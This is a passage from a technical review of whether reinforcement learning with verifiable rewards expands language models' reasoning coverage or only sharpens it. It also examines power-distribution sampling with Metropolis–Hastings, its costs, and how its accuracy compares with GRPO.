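$$\binom{256}{c}\Big/\binom{512}{c}.$$

This is 50% for one success, 3% for five and under 1% for seven. Of the 38 problems gained by the end, 17 had at least two successes and only three had at least five. The losses are much better established, because 32 of the 152 lost problems had at least five successes under the base model. If training had changed nothing, gains and losses with at least five successes would be about equally common.

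### Where the losses fall

The base model solved each of the other 120 lost problems between one and four times in 256 attempts, a success rate below 2%. Chance has the most influence on problems like these, but there is also reason to expect training to damage them. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, a July 2026 paper by Todd Zhou, attributes the fall in pass@k at large k, which it calls "pass@k inversion", to rarely solved problems. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight answers contain no right answer, and GRPO gets no training signal from them. Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps changing the shared parameters, so the rare solution can disappear before training has rewarded it often enough to preserve it.

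Zhou illustrates the consequence with an idealised model in which training raises the success rate to 100% on problems that start above some threshold and lowers it to zero on those that start below. If the threshold lies between 1% and 30%, a problem that the base model solves 30% of the time gains 70 percentage points in pass@1 but hardly changes in pass@256, which was already almost 100%. A problem that the base model solves 1% of the time loses one point in pass@1 and 92 points in pass@256.

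Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO three times with different random seeds. He sorted 3,000 held-out problems by the base model's success rate, which he estimated from separate samples. He calls the range between roughly 0.2% and 10% the boundary. On these problems, pass@256 fell by 39 points on average, and the trained models failed to solve an average of 654 problems that the base model had solved.

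He also tried a remedy called Per-Problem Base Anchoring, which draws eight answers from the original base model for each training problem. GRPO trains on the problem as usual if at least one answer is right. Otherwise, a penalty for drifting away from the base model replaces the usual training signal. The average loss on boundary problems fell to 91, and pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test problems rose from 68.3% to 73.0%, above the base model's 69.1%.

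Two inconsistencies make these figures hard to rely on. Zhou reports an average of 654 lost boundary problems but only 201 lost problems overall, which is impossible if both counts cover the same 3,000 problems. His scores for the base model and the first GRPO run also match, to one decimal place, those that Yue and colleagues published for the same model before and after 150 steps. They match on both benchmarks, for pass@1 and pass@256, although Zhou describes a run of 1,000 steps. Separate training runs would hardly ever agree so closely. The argument about rare solutions is sound without these numbers, and the 120 losses in Chen and colleagues' data are consistent with it. But the size of the effect is uncertain, and both papers tested only Qwen models on mathematics.

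### Training on failures

Zhou's remedy keeps the model unchanged on problems with no observed success. Chen and colleagues instead trained only on such problems, using at each step those on which all eight answers were wrong. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256, with larger drops at higher success rates.

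This experiment could not use GRPO, which gives every answer an advantage of zero when all the answers in a group are wrong. Chen and colleagues instead gave each wrong answer a reward of −1, which makes it less likely. Because probabilities sum to one, other answers become more likely overall, and some of them may be right. Such an update includes no correct solution to the problem, so a resulting gain in coverage is easier to explain as better use of what the model could already produce than as a new way of solving problems.

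The base model can also solve some of the selected problems. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, it will get eight wrong answers in a row 66% of the time, although its pass@256 on that problem is almost 1. The experiment shows that RL can widen coverage when it trains on the right problems, but not how many of those problems the base model could not solve.

From this result Chen and colleagues developed Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), which gives each problem a weight in the following way.

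1. The model answers the problem $n=8$ times, and a program counts the right answers, $m$.
2. BBG starts from the assumption that every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and updates it on the count. This gives a Beta distribution with parameters $m+1$ and $n-m+1$.
3. The weight is the average of $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ over that distribution, or the expected benefit to pass@k of raising $p$.
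4. Problems whose weight is below a small cut-off drop out of the update.

The main experiments set $k$ to 16, which gives weights of 6.0 for a problem with no right answers, 2.1 for one, 0.7 for two and 0.2 for three. BBG gives no weight to problems with four or more. The starting assumption is optimistic, since it implies an expected pass@256 of 97% even for a problem with no successes in eight attempts, but BBG only has to rank problems correctly.

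BBG builds on an earlier method, weighted REINFORCE, which gives right answers less influence than wrong ones. The last row of the table shows weighted REINFORCE alone, stopped after five epochs instead of 20.

| Model | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5 | 96.2 | 7.4 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 77.5 | 93.0 | 10.8 | 46.7 |
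| BBG | 75.6 | 96.6 | 9.9 | 63.3 |
| Weighted REINFORCE, 5 epochs | 74.0 | 96.6 | 9.1 | 53.3 |

On OlympiadBench, BBG equalled the base model's pass@256 of 78.5%, and on Minerva it scored 81.1% against the base model's 80.9%. GRPO fell below the base model at large k on both. BBG's single-attempt accuracy was lower than GRPO's, however, at 37.1% against 39.6% on OlympiadBench.

These results show that RL can improve accuracy substantially without losing coverage, but they are weaker evidence that it adds coverage. Outside AIME, BBG's pass@256 is within half a point of the base model's, and on AIME the ten-point gain amounts to three questions from a single training run. Stopping weighted REINFORCE early also achieves much of the benefit without weighting by problem.

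A separate experiment supports the emphasis on wrong answers. *AGPO* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trained the same base model on the same 7,500 problems with a method that also penalises wrong answers when the whole group is wrong. The resulting model scored 75.3% at 256 attempts on their Olympiad benchmark, compared with 74.4% for the base model and 72.0% for GRPO. Unlike BBG, it also beat GRPO on single attempts (38.6% against 37.5%). Even plain GRPO scored higher than the base model on AIME 2024 at 256 attempts (73.3% against 70.0%), but the difference is one question.

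It remains unclear which part of ordinary training causes the damage. Zhou's remedy keeps updating on problems the model already solves, so it should not work well if those updates are the cause. If the cause is instead the neglect of rarely solved problems, dropping easy problems, as BBG does, should matter less than it appears to.

### Reliable steps and long solutions

RL could also add ability by making the parts of a solution more reliable. Suppose a problem needs ten steps, each of which the base model gets right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The whole solution succeeds with probability $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6%. If RL raises each step to 95%, the whole solution succeeds 60% of the time. The effect grows with length:

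| Steps | Base model, one attempt | Base model, 256 attempts | After RL, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | 100% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 79% | 60% |
| 20 | 0.004% | 0.9% | 36% |

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (February 2026) tests this argument. Zhilin Wang and colleagues invented four algebraic systems that models are unlikely to have been trained on. In one, each element is three letters, and combining two elements means adding the letters' positions in the alphabet (counting A as 0 and wrapping around after Z), so A,C,Z combined with B,B,C gives B,D,B. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO on 12,800 single operations, then tested them on 800 problems that chained two to five operations.

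A problem counted as out of reach if the starting model failed all 128 attempts, and as solved if the trained model then succeeded at least 12.5% of the time. After RL, the model solved 22.6% of the out-of-reach problems, with an average success rate of about 60% on those it solved. This jump is too large for sampling noise to explain. Accuracy on a whole problem also correlated with the product of the accuracies on its steps, at between 0.69 and 0.96.

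The threshold for "out of reach" is loose, however. In Wang and colleagues' example, a model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. Such a model has a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts. Most of the models had also been instruction-tuned, and average reward at the start of training was close to zero even on single operations, so some of the improvement may come from learning to follow unfamiliar notation. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations that they had previously done well.

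Whether this counts as new ability depends on whether one looks at single steps or whole solutions. On the sharpening view, RL made correct steps that were already common more likely, which made the long solution more likely too. On the discovery view, a model that would have needed about 27,000 attempts to solve a twenty-step problem has gained an ability if it can now solve the problem in three.

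Whether sampling could replace RL here depends on how the correct step ranks among the alternatives. If the model gives the correct step a 60% probability, a decoder that always picked the most likely step would solve the problem every time without any training. If the correct step has a 30% probability and a single wrong step has the other 70%, the same decoder would always fail. RL could still raise the 30%, although there are theoretical lower bounds on how many checked answers this takes.

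### Learning to combine skills

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample to the multiplicative argument's assumption that a model which can do each step can also chain them. The task is to predict what an artificial function does to a string of characters. The model first learned the individual functions by ordinary next-token training. RL on single functions made it better at those, but it still could not combine them.

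RL on combinations of two functions had a much larger effect. The model learned to handle unseen pairs and chains longer than any in the RL training. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 30% on chains of three functions and about 15% on chains of four. The skill also transferred to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results. The RL gains are stronger evidence for discovery than a rise in step accuracy, because the model already had the separate skills but lacked a general way to combine them.

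This result probably differs from Wang and colleagues' because the models had different limitations. Their models could already work through a chain of similar operations and mostly needed to make fewer mistakes, while the model in the string task could not yet chain operations. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes studies in which RL shifted a model's remaining errors towards the basic tasks, as one would expect if RL had taught it to organise those tasks.

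In other experiments too, training on separate skills was often not enough for models to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) used RL to train models on pairs of mathematical skills separately. The models often exceeded 69% accuracy on each skill but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but training on individual skills improves performance on combined tasks less reliably.

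Practice on combinations helps in more realistic settings too. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. After RL on these pairs, a 4B model reached 69% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40% after RL on the original problems. A 30B model reached 78% with the pairs and 58% with the original problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL, the models could handle more numbers than in training and expressions with structures they had not seen, but they remained weak on some deeply nested ones.

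RL may still need some examples that combine skills to start from. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chained calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. When the supervised training before RL included two-part chains, RL on chains of three to five parts extended the skill. Without such examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part. The paper notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. One possible reason for the difference is that a model that has never chained calculations almost never solves a three-part problem, so it earns almost no reward to learn from. Yuan and colleagues began RL with two-part problems, which a model is more likely to solve by chance.

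Recalling facts is different, because a model cannot work out an isolated fact by combining skills. On three sets of factual questions, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that RL models had a clear lead over base models at up to 64 attempts, but the lead narrowed as attempts approached 256. The paper concludes that RL mainly makes it easier for the model to retrieve facts it had already stored.

### Longer training and larger models

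ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged RL, makes the best-known claim that more training can widen coverage. *CoScale-RL* (2026) summarises the claim as prolonged training itself being able to extend what a model can solve. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes an argument that this can happen if the tasks are new to the model and training continues long enough.

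Longer training alone is clearly not enough to increase coverage. Coverage fell as training went on in both Chen and colleagues' experiment and Yue and colleagues' 450-step run. Both used competition mathematics, which the base models had probably seen a lot of, and Chen and colleagues repeated the same problems 20 times. If prolonged training does help, the variety and novelty of the tasks probably matter more than the number of steps.

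The order of the training problems and the model's starting point also seem to matter. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) chose training problems according to what the model could currently solve. Its models scored higher than their base models at 256 attempts, while ordinary RLVR scored slightly lower than the base models on average. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that RL lowered a partly pretrained model's pass@32 on GSM8K when supervised fine-tuning came first, but raised it when RL was applied directly to the same model. Part of that rise may come from learning the answer format, which fine-tuning would already have taught.

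Most published comparisons use models of 32 billion parameters or fewer. The developers of the leading proprietary models do not appear to have published any comparison of their base and RL models at large k. Cheng and colleagues found contrasting results for 7B and 32B models, which suggests that findings from smaller models may not hold for larger ones.

*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a frontier-scale test. It applied RL directly to base models with 104 billion and one trillion parameters. The larger model learned faster, reaching 89% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps, compared with 72% for the smaller one after 5,200. In one of these runs (the paper does not specify which), pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept improving. Tang and colleagues interpret this as a phase of discovery followed by a longer phase of sharpening.

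The early rise differs from the usual crossover. But Tang and colleagues publish only a curve for the early part of training and don't report which problems the model became able or unable to solve. Their reward also included a point for correct formatting, and they gradually raised the limit on answer length from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, so some of the rise could come from answers that began to meet the format or length requirements. They also claim only a modest kind of discovery, in which RL unlocks dormant abilities but cannot supply mathematical concepts or proof techniques missing from pretraining.

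## The power distribution and how to sample from it

If the sharpening view is right, sampling from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution should bring similar gains without training. Karan and Du published a method for doing this in October 2025.

### The definition

Let $p(x)$ be the base model's probability of a whole trace $x$. For an exponent $\alpha$ above 1, the power distribution is

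$$\pi_\alpha(x)=\frac{p(x)^\alpha}{Z_\alpha},\qquad Z_\alpha=\sum_{x'}p(x')^\alpha,$$

where the sum runs over every possible trace. Raising probabilities to a power widens the ratios between them. At $\alpha=4$, the value Karan and Du use for reasoning tasks, a trace that is twice as likely as another under the base model becomes 16 times as likely. At $\alpha=1$ the formula gives back the base model, and as $\alpha$ grows, the probability gathers on the single most likely trace. The ranking of traces never changes, so the power distribution can favour correct traces only to the extent that the base model already ranks them highly.

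### Why a low temperature gives something else

Sampling at temperature $1/\alpha$ also raises probabilities to the power $\alpha$, but the resulting distribution is different. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) explains that temperature sampling rescales the probabilities at every token, while the power distribution rescales them once, over complete answers.

A model with two tokens and two-token traces is enough to show the effect. Suppose the base model gives the trace ab a probability of 0.44, and ba and bb 0.28 each, and never produces aa. (These are the numbers from the first version of Karan and Du's paper, which add up to only 0.90 there, rescaled and rounded.) With $\alpha=2$, the three distributions are:

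| Trace | Base model | Temperature 1/2 | Power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 44% | 38.2% | 55.3% |
| ba | 28% | 30.9% | 22.4% |
| bb | 28% | 30.9% | 22.4% |

Temperature sampling chooses the first token by squaring the total probability of the traces that start with each option. This gives $0.44^2=0.194$ for $a$ and $0.56^2=0.314$ for $b$, so it starts with $a$ 38.2% of the time. The power distribution squares each trace's probability before adding, which gives 0.194 for $a$ and $0.28^2+0.28^2=0.157$ for $b$, so it starts with $a$ 55.3% of the time. Temperature sampling therefore makes $a$ less likely than the base model's 44%, while the power distribution makes it more likely.

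In general, the weight of a candidate token is a sum of powers under the power distribution and a power of a sum under temperature sampling:

$$w_{\text{power}}=\sum_{\text{futures}}p(\text{prefix, token, future})^\alpha,\qquad w_{\text{temp}}=\Big(\sum_{\text{futures}}p(\text{prefix, token, future})\Big)^\alpha.$$

The first weight equals the second multiplied by $\sum p(\text{future}\mid\text{prefix, token})^\alpha$. This factor is 1 if the token has only one possible continuation, and $1/N^{\alpha-1}$ if it has $N$ equally likely ones. With ten equally likely continuations and $\alpha=4$, the first weight is 1/1,000 of the second.

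Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, extend this to any two candidate tokens. They use the Rényi entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution $q$ is:

$$H_\alpha(q)=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_z q(z)^\alpha.$$

The power distribution multiplies the odds of token a against token b under temperature sampling by $\exp[(\alpha-1)(H_\alpha(q_b)-H_\alpha(q_a))]$, where $q_a$ and $q_b$ are the distributions of what follows each token and $H_\alpha$ is the Rényi entropy of order $\alpha$. In the example, $H_\alpha(q_a)$ is 0 and $H_\alpha(q_b)$ is $\log 2$, so the power distribution doubles the odds of a, from 0.62 to 1.23.

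*Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (Felix Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026) proves that temperature sampling and the power distribution can be arbitrarily close to disjoint, even for two-token traces. Suppose token a has a probability of 1/11 and one continuation, while token b has a probability of 10/11 and 10,000 equally likely continuations. At $\alpha=2$, temperature sampling starts with a about 1% of the time, while the power distribution starts with a about 99% of the time.

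Karan and Du argue that this behaviour suits reasoning, where a few early tokens can decide whether a solution succeeds. A likely token may lead only to many continuations that are each unlikely, and the power distribution lowers the probability of such tokens. Consistent with this argument, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Sample Where You Struggle* that wrong answers on three benchmarks tended to have higher total next-token entropy than right ones, although total entropy also rises with answer length.

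The same property can hurt, because the power distribution is defined over traces rather than answers. Suppose one opening token has 80% probability and leads to ten equally likely continuations, while another has 20% and leads to one. At $\alpha=4$, temperature sampling picks the more likely token 99.6% of the time, but the power distribution picks it only 20% of the time. This helps if the ten continuations are different guesses. But if they are ten wordings of the same correct solution, the power distribution has cut the probability of a correct answer from 80% to 20%.

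### Why direct sampling is impossible in practice

Computing $p(x)^\alpha$ for a given trace takes a single pass through the model. Turning it into a probability requires dividing by $Z_\alpha$, which sums over all possible traces, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{3000}$ possible traces of 600 tokens. Generating one token at a time does not avoid the problem because, as *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) notes, the exact probability of each next token involves sums over all possible completions. Tomihari and Sato's formula implies that a rule using only next-token probabilities cannot recover these sums in general, since two equally probable tokens can lead to very different completions.

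Another option would be to draw traces from the base model and weight each one in proportion to $p(x)^{\alpha-1}$. If two traces' natural log-probabilities differ by 10, which is a small gap for traces hundreds of tokens long, their weights at $\alpha=4$ differ by a factor of $10^{13}$. One draw would have practically all the weight, so the computation spent generating the others would be wasted.

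### Sampling by proposal and rejection

Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings (MH) algorithm, which physicists developed in the 1950s for this kind of problem. MH starts from some trace $x$ and repeatedly proposes a changed version $x'$. Let $q(x'\mid x)$ be the probability of proposing $x'$ from $x$. The algorithm accepts the proposal with probability

$$A(x\to x')=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(x')^\alpha}{p(x)^\alpha}\cdot\frac{q(x\mid x')}{q(x'\mid x)}\right\}$$

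and otherwise keeps $x$. The constant $Z_\alpha$ would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels, and the rule needs only quantities that the model can compute.

To see why the rule aims at the right distribution, imagine a very large number of chains whose current traces already follow $\pi_\alpha$. The share of chains that move from $x$ to $x'$ in one step is

$$\pi_\alpha(x)\,q(x'\mid x)\,A(x\to x')=\min\{\pi_\alpha(x)\,q(x'\mid x),\ \pi_\alpha(x')\,q(x\mid x')\}.$$

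Swapping $x$ and $x'$ leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so equal numbers of chains move in each direction and the overall distribution stays at $\pi_\alpha$.

Running MH on complete traces from the start would be slow, so Karan and Du build up the answer in blocks of $B$ tokens:

1. Extend the current text by one block, sampling from the base model at a low temperature.
2. Pick a cut uniformly at random from all the positions generated so far.
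3. Keep the text before the cut and regenerate everything from there to the end of the current block, at the same low temperature.
4. Compute the acceptance probability from the old and new versions of the regenerated part. The text before the cut is the same in both, so it cancels.
5. Accept the new version with that probability, or keep the old one.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a total of $N$ times, then take the result as the prefix for the next block and return to step 1.

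For reasoning tasks, the experiments use $\alpha=4$, $B=192$ and $N=10$, with a proposal temperature of 1/4 and a maximum length of 3,072 tokens (16 blocks). The procedure uses no checker and returns one answer.

The algorithm can still change a prefix after step 6 carries it forward, because a later cut can fall anywhere in the text, including the first block. This matters because the early stages have the wrong target. While working on block $k$, the algorithm targets the power distribution over texts of $kB$ tokens, which doesn't account for anything after that block. In the two-token example with a block of one token, the first stage would choose the token *a* first 38.2% of the time, as temperature sampling does. The algorithm could move towards 55.3% only in the second stage, when a cut reaches back to the first token.

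### One acceptance decision

Suppose two tokens follow a cut. The base model gives "Factor" a 40% probability of coming first and "Expand" 60%. After "Factor", one token has a probability of 90% and another 10%. After "Expand", two tokens have a probability of 50% each. The current text has "Factor" followed by the 90% token, and the proposal has "Expand" followed by one of the 50% tokens.

| | Current text | Proposed text |
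|---|---|---|
| Base probability $p$ | 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36 | 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 |
| $p^4$ | 0.0168 | 0.0081 |
| Probability $q$ of generating it at temperature 1/4 | 0.165 | 0.418 |

The values of $q$ come from raising each next-token probability to the fourth power and rescaling. For "Expand", for example, this gives $0.6^4/(0.6^4+0.4^4)=0.835$, and multiplying by 0.5 for the second token gives 0.418. The acceptance probability is therefore

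$$\frac{0.0081}{0.0168}\times\frac{0.165}{0.418}=0.482\times0.395=0.19.$$

The algorithm draws a random number between 0 and 1 and accepts the proposal if the number is at most 0.19. If it draws 0.35, it rejects the proposal and keeps "Factor". The ratio for the reverse move is 5.25, so the algorithm would always accept that move.

The proposal terms correct for how often the model proposes each option. At temperature 1/4, the model generates "Expand" far more often than "Factor", so the algorithm has to reject "Expand" more often. If the algorithm kept cutting at this position, the share of "Factor" would settle at 50.9%, its exact share under the power distribution. Temperature sampling alone would produce "Factor" 16.5% of the time, and MH without the proposal terms would settle at about 29%.

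Setting the proposal temperature to $1/\alpha$ also simplifies the ratio. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo et al., 2026) shows that $p^\alpha$ divided by the proposal probability is then a product with one factor per token, $\sum_v p(v\mid\text{text so far})^\alpha$, where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The factor is 1 when the next token is certain and smaller when the probability is more spread out. It is 0.656 after "Factor" and 0.125 after "Expand", and $0.125/0.656$ gives the same 0.19. The decision therefore depends on how concentrated the next-token probabilities were along each version, not on the probabilities of the particular tokens drawn.

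Over a real answer, hundreds of such factors multiply. If the difference between "Factor" and "Expand" recurred at 20 positions, the acceptance probability would fall from 0.19 to about $4\times10^{-15}$. Most accept-or-reject decisions are close to certain. *PreSTO* (Jiang, Theodoropoulos and Deng, 2026) tested MH power sampling with five models on seven datasets, with answers of up to 1,024 tokens. Depending on the model and dataset, between 56% and 95% of the decisions had an acceptance probability within 0.01 of 0 or 1.

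### What the sampler costs

While the algorithm works on block $k$, the text is $kB$ tokens long, and a random cut leaves half of it to regenerate on average. With $N$ proposals per block and a final length of $T$ tokens, the expected number of regenerated tokens is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{T/B}N\,\frac{kB}{2}=\frac{NT^2}{4B}+\frac{NT}{4}.$$

Karan and Du keep only the first term, which dominates for long answers. Ordinary sampling generates $T$ tokens, so their sampler generates about $NT/(4B)$ times as many. Its answers on MATH-500 averaged 679 tokens, which gives a ratio of $10\times679/(4\times192)=8.84$. The base model's answers were shorter, averaging 600 tokens. This is slightly surprising, because every additional token lowers a trace's probability, so the power distribution should favour short traces.

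The figure of 8.84 is an underestimate. Azizi and colleagues keep the second term and also count the $T$ tokens of the initial extensions, which gives a multiple of $1+N(T/B+1)/4$, or 12.3 at the same length. That formula still treats 679 tokens as about three and a half blocks, whereas the algorithm would make ten proposals at each of four lengths (192, 384, 576 and 679 tokens). Counting these directly gives about 14.5. Because the number of tokens generated grows with the square of the answer's length, a few very long answers also raise the average above the number generated for an average-length answer.

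At the maximum length of 3,072 tokens, the short formula gives a multiple of 40 and the fuller one 43.5. Larger blocks would lower these multiples, but each new block would then start further from its target and need more proposals. Token count alone doesn't determine running time, because the proposals have to run one after another, each starting from the outcome of the one before. Several later samplers try to avoid this delay.

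### Mixing time

MH converges to the power distribution as the number of steps goes to infinity, provided that the chain can reach every trace and does not get locked into a fixed cycle. Karan and Du's proposals meet both conditions. A cut at the first token can lead to any trace, and regeneration can also reproduce the current text. (Adding top-p to the proposals would break the first condition.)

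This guarantee puts no bound on the number of steps needed. The mixing time is the number of steps after which the chain's distribution is within a chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of the target, whatever the starting trace. The usual distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of traces. If it is 0.01, the probabilities of any set of traces differ by at most one percentage point. Mixing times can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and Karan and Du acknowledge that this is a risk for long token sequences.

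The example above shows why ten steps may be too few. Suppose the choice between "Factor" and "Expand" comes at the 30th token, but the difference in predictability between the two routes appears only in the fourth block, when the text is 768 tokens long. Apart from that token, the two routes are equally probable until then, so the chain enters the fourth block with "Factor" at 16.5%, while the target is now 50.9%. A proposal can change the choice only if the cut falls within the first 30 tokens. This happens 3.9% of the time, so the chance that at least one of the ten proposals has a cut that early is 33%. After ten steps, the share of "Factor" has risen only to 20.6%, and coming within one percentage point of the target would take about 280 steps.

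Felix Zhou and colleagues prove a more general result for an idealised tree of solutions in which all routes are about equally likely. With uniform cuts, the mixing time is at least proportional to $T/b$, where $b$ is the position of the first real decision. If the model chooses between two proof strategies in the first few tokens of a long answer, most cuts fall after that choice and only rewrite the details of the chosen strategy.

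They also tested whether the position of a cut matters in real answers. For each MATH-500 problem, they generated one solution and picked five positions where the next-token entropy had just jumped sharply and five where it had hardly risen or had fallen. They then regenerated the rest of the solution 16 times from each position. The share of the 16 final answers that were distinct averaged 0.63 after the sharp jumps and 0.47 at the other positions. So the position matters, but less than in the idealised tree, where a cut away from a decision leaves the next step unchanged. Guo and colleagues found a related source of waste in code, where 56.7% of the blocks in HumanEval answers had low entropy throughout. Proposals that start in such blocks tend to change little.

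Building the answer in blocks helps to some extent. In the first block, a cut reaches the first 30 tokens 16% of the time, so the algorithm has several chances to revise an early choice while the text is short. But it bases those revisions only on the text generated so far. If a choice proves bad only much later, it has to be corrected in a later block, where cuts rarely reach back that far.

Two of Karan and Du's results bear on whether ten steps per block are enough for the chain to converge. On MATH-500, accuracy rose steadily up to ten steps and then levelled off, either because the chain had converged or because it was stuck near a likely trace and rejecting almost every proposal. Stronger evidence comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general requests whose answers another model grades, where a proposal temperature of 0.5 gave better scores. The proposal affects how fast a chain converges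 but not what it converges to, so it should not affect answer quality once the chain has run long enough. The better scores therefore imply that the chain had not converged, unless the improvement was noise.

*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) concludes that existing samplers do not reach the power distribution on realistic budgets. The accuracy of Karan and Du's method therefore reflects their particular ten-step procedure, and exact samples from the power distribution could score higher or lower.

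## Accuracy and cost of power sampling compared with RL

Karan and Du tested their sampler on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, a smaller, instruction-tuned model. They compared it with ordinary sampling at temperatures 1 and 1/4, and with the same models after GRPO on the 7,500 MATH training problems. Each method gave one answer per question. The AlpacaEval 2.0 score is the percentage of 805 requests on which a GPT-4-turbo judge prefers the model's answer to GPT-4-turbo's, adjusted for answer length.

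| Model and method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** | | | | |
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 1.6 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 | 2.1 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 | 2.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 | 2.4 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | | | | |
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 7.1 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 5.3 |
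| Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 8.6 |
| GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 7.6 |
| **Phi-3.5-mini-instruct** | | | | |
| Ordinary sampling | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 | 14.8 |
| Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 | 18.2 |
| Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 | 17.7 |
| GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 | 16.7 |

On MATH-500, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 28.9 points. Power sampling recovered 87% of that gain, but low temperature alone recovered 67% with no extra compute. For Qwen2.5-7B, power sampling recovered 86% and low temperature 54%. Most of the improvement over the base model therefore comes from sharpening its distribution in any way, and looking ahead to whole traces adds another six to eight points.

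The differences on the other benchmarks are harder to interpret, because most are too small for a single run per method to show which is better. On GPQA, GRPO leads power sampling by two questions out of 198 for one Qwen model and seven for the other. On HumanEval, power sampling leads by six and ten problems out of 164. When Guo and colleagues ran the same sampler eight times on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its scores had a standard deviation of 1.0 point on MATH-500, 2.3 on HumanEval and 4.1 on GPQA.

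The GRPO models were also trained only on mathematics. The HumanEval and AlpacaEval results show that power sampling has the advantage of carrying over to tasks the model wasn't trained for, but not that it beats RL on code. A fair comparison on code would need a model trained with unit tests as the reward, which Karan and Du did not include.

### The Phi result

Power sampling's largest margin over RL in the table is 59.8 points, for Phi on HumanEval. GRPO training had mostly failed for this model, lowering its HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4% and raising its score on MATH-500, the benchmark it trained for, by only 0.6 points. Low-temperature sampling from the original model already beats the GRPO version by 45 points on HumanEval.

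Even the original model's score is doubtful. Two later groups measured the same model on the same benchmark:

| Measured by | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | MH power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karan and Du | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 |
| Felix Zhou and colleagues | 40.5 | 62.2 | 64.9 |
| Azizi and colleagues | 51.8 | 65.9 | 62.8 |

Power sampling scores 15 points higher than low-temperature sampling in the first row, 3 points higher in the second and 3 points lower in the third. The studies use slightly different settings, but differences this large in ordinary sampling scores probably come from the prompt or from how each group extracted code from the answer. I therefore put little weight on HumanEval margins between scores from different papers.

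Replications came closer to the original result on MATH-500. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Guo and colleagues' eight runs averaged 72.1%, and Felix Zhou and colleagues got 73.1%, compared with the original 74.8%. At these scores, power sampling would recover about 80% of the RL gain instead of 87%, and would lead low-temperature sampling by three to five points.

### Estimating what follows each token

*Scalable Power Sampling*, from January 2026, does without the original sampler's chain of consecutive proposals. It estimates the factor that separates the power distribution from temperature sampling, which can be rewritten as an average over continuations the model generates itself:

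$$\zeta=\sum_{\text{futures}}p(\text{future})^{\alpha}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{future}\sim p}\left[p(\text{future})^{\alpha-1}\right].$$

The method estimates this average by looking ahead:

1. Take the eight most probable candidates for the next step.
2. Generate eight continuations, called rollouts, from each candidate, up to a limited length.
3. Average $p(\text{rollout})^{\alpha-1}$ over each candidate's rollouts to estimate its $\zeta$.
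4. Multiply each estimate by the candidate's own probability to the power $\alpha$, rescale, and draw one candidate.

Each estimate of $\zeta$ is right on average, but the rescaling in step 4 divides one estimate by a sum of others, and a ratio of unbiased estimates is biased. The method reduces this bias with the jackknife, a standard correction that recomputes the result with each rollout left out in turn. With $M$ rollouts, the correction makes the bias shrink in proportion to $1/M^2$ instead of $1/M$. Without it, accuracy fell by 4.3% on average.

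The estimate is still noisy after the correction because, as with weighted draws of whole traces, one rollout can have nearly all the weight. The average over eight rollouts is therefore often little more than the score of the most likely one. In practice, the method may behave more like a search for likely continuations than an accurate estimate of the sum.

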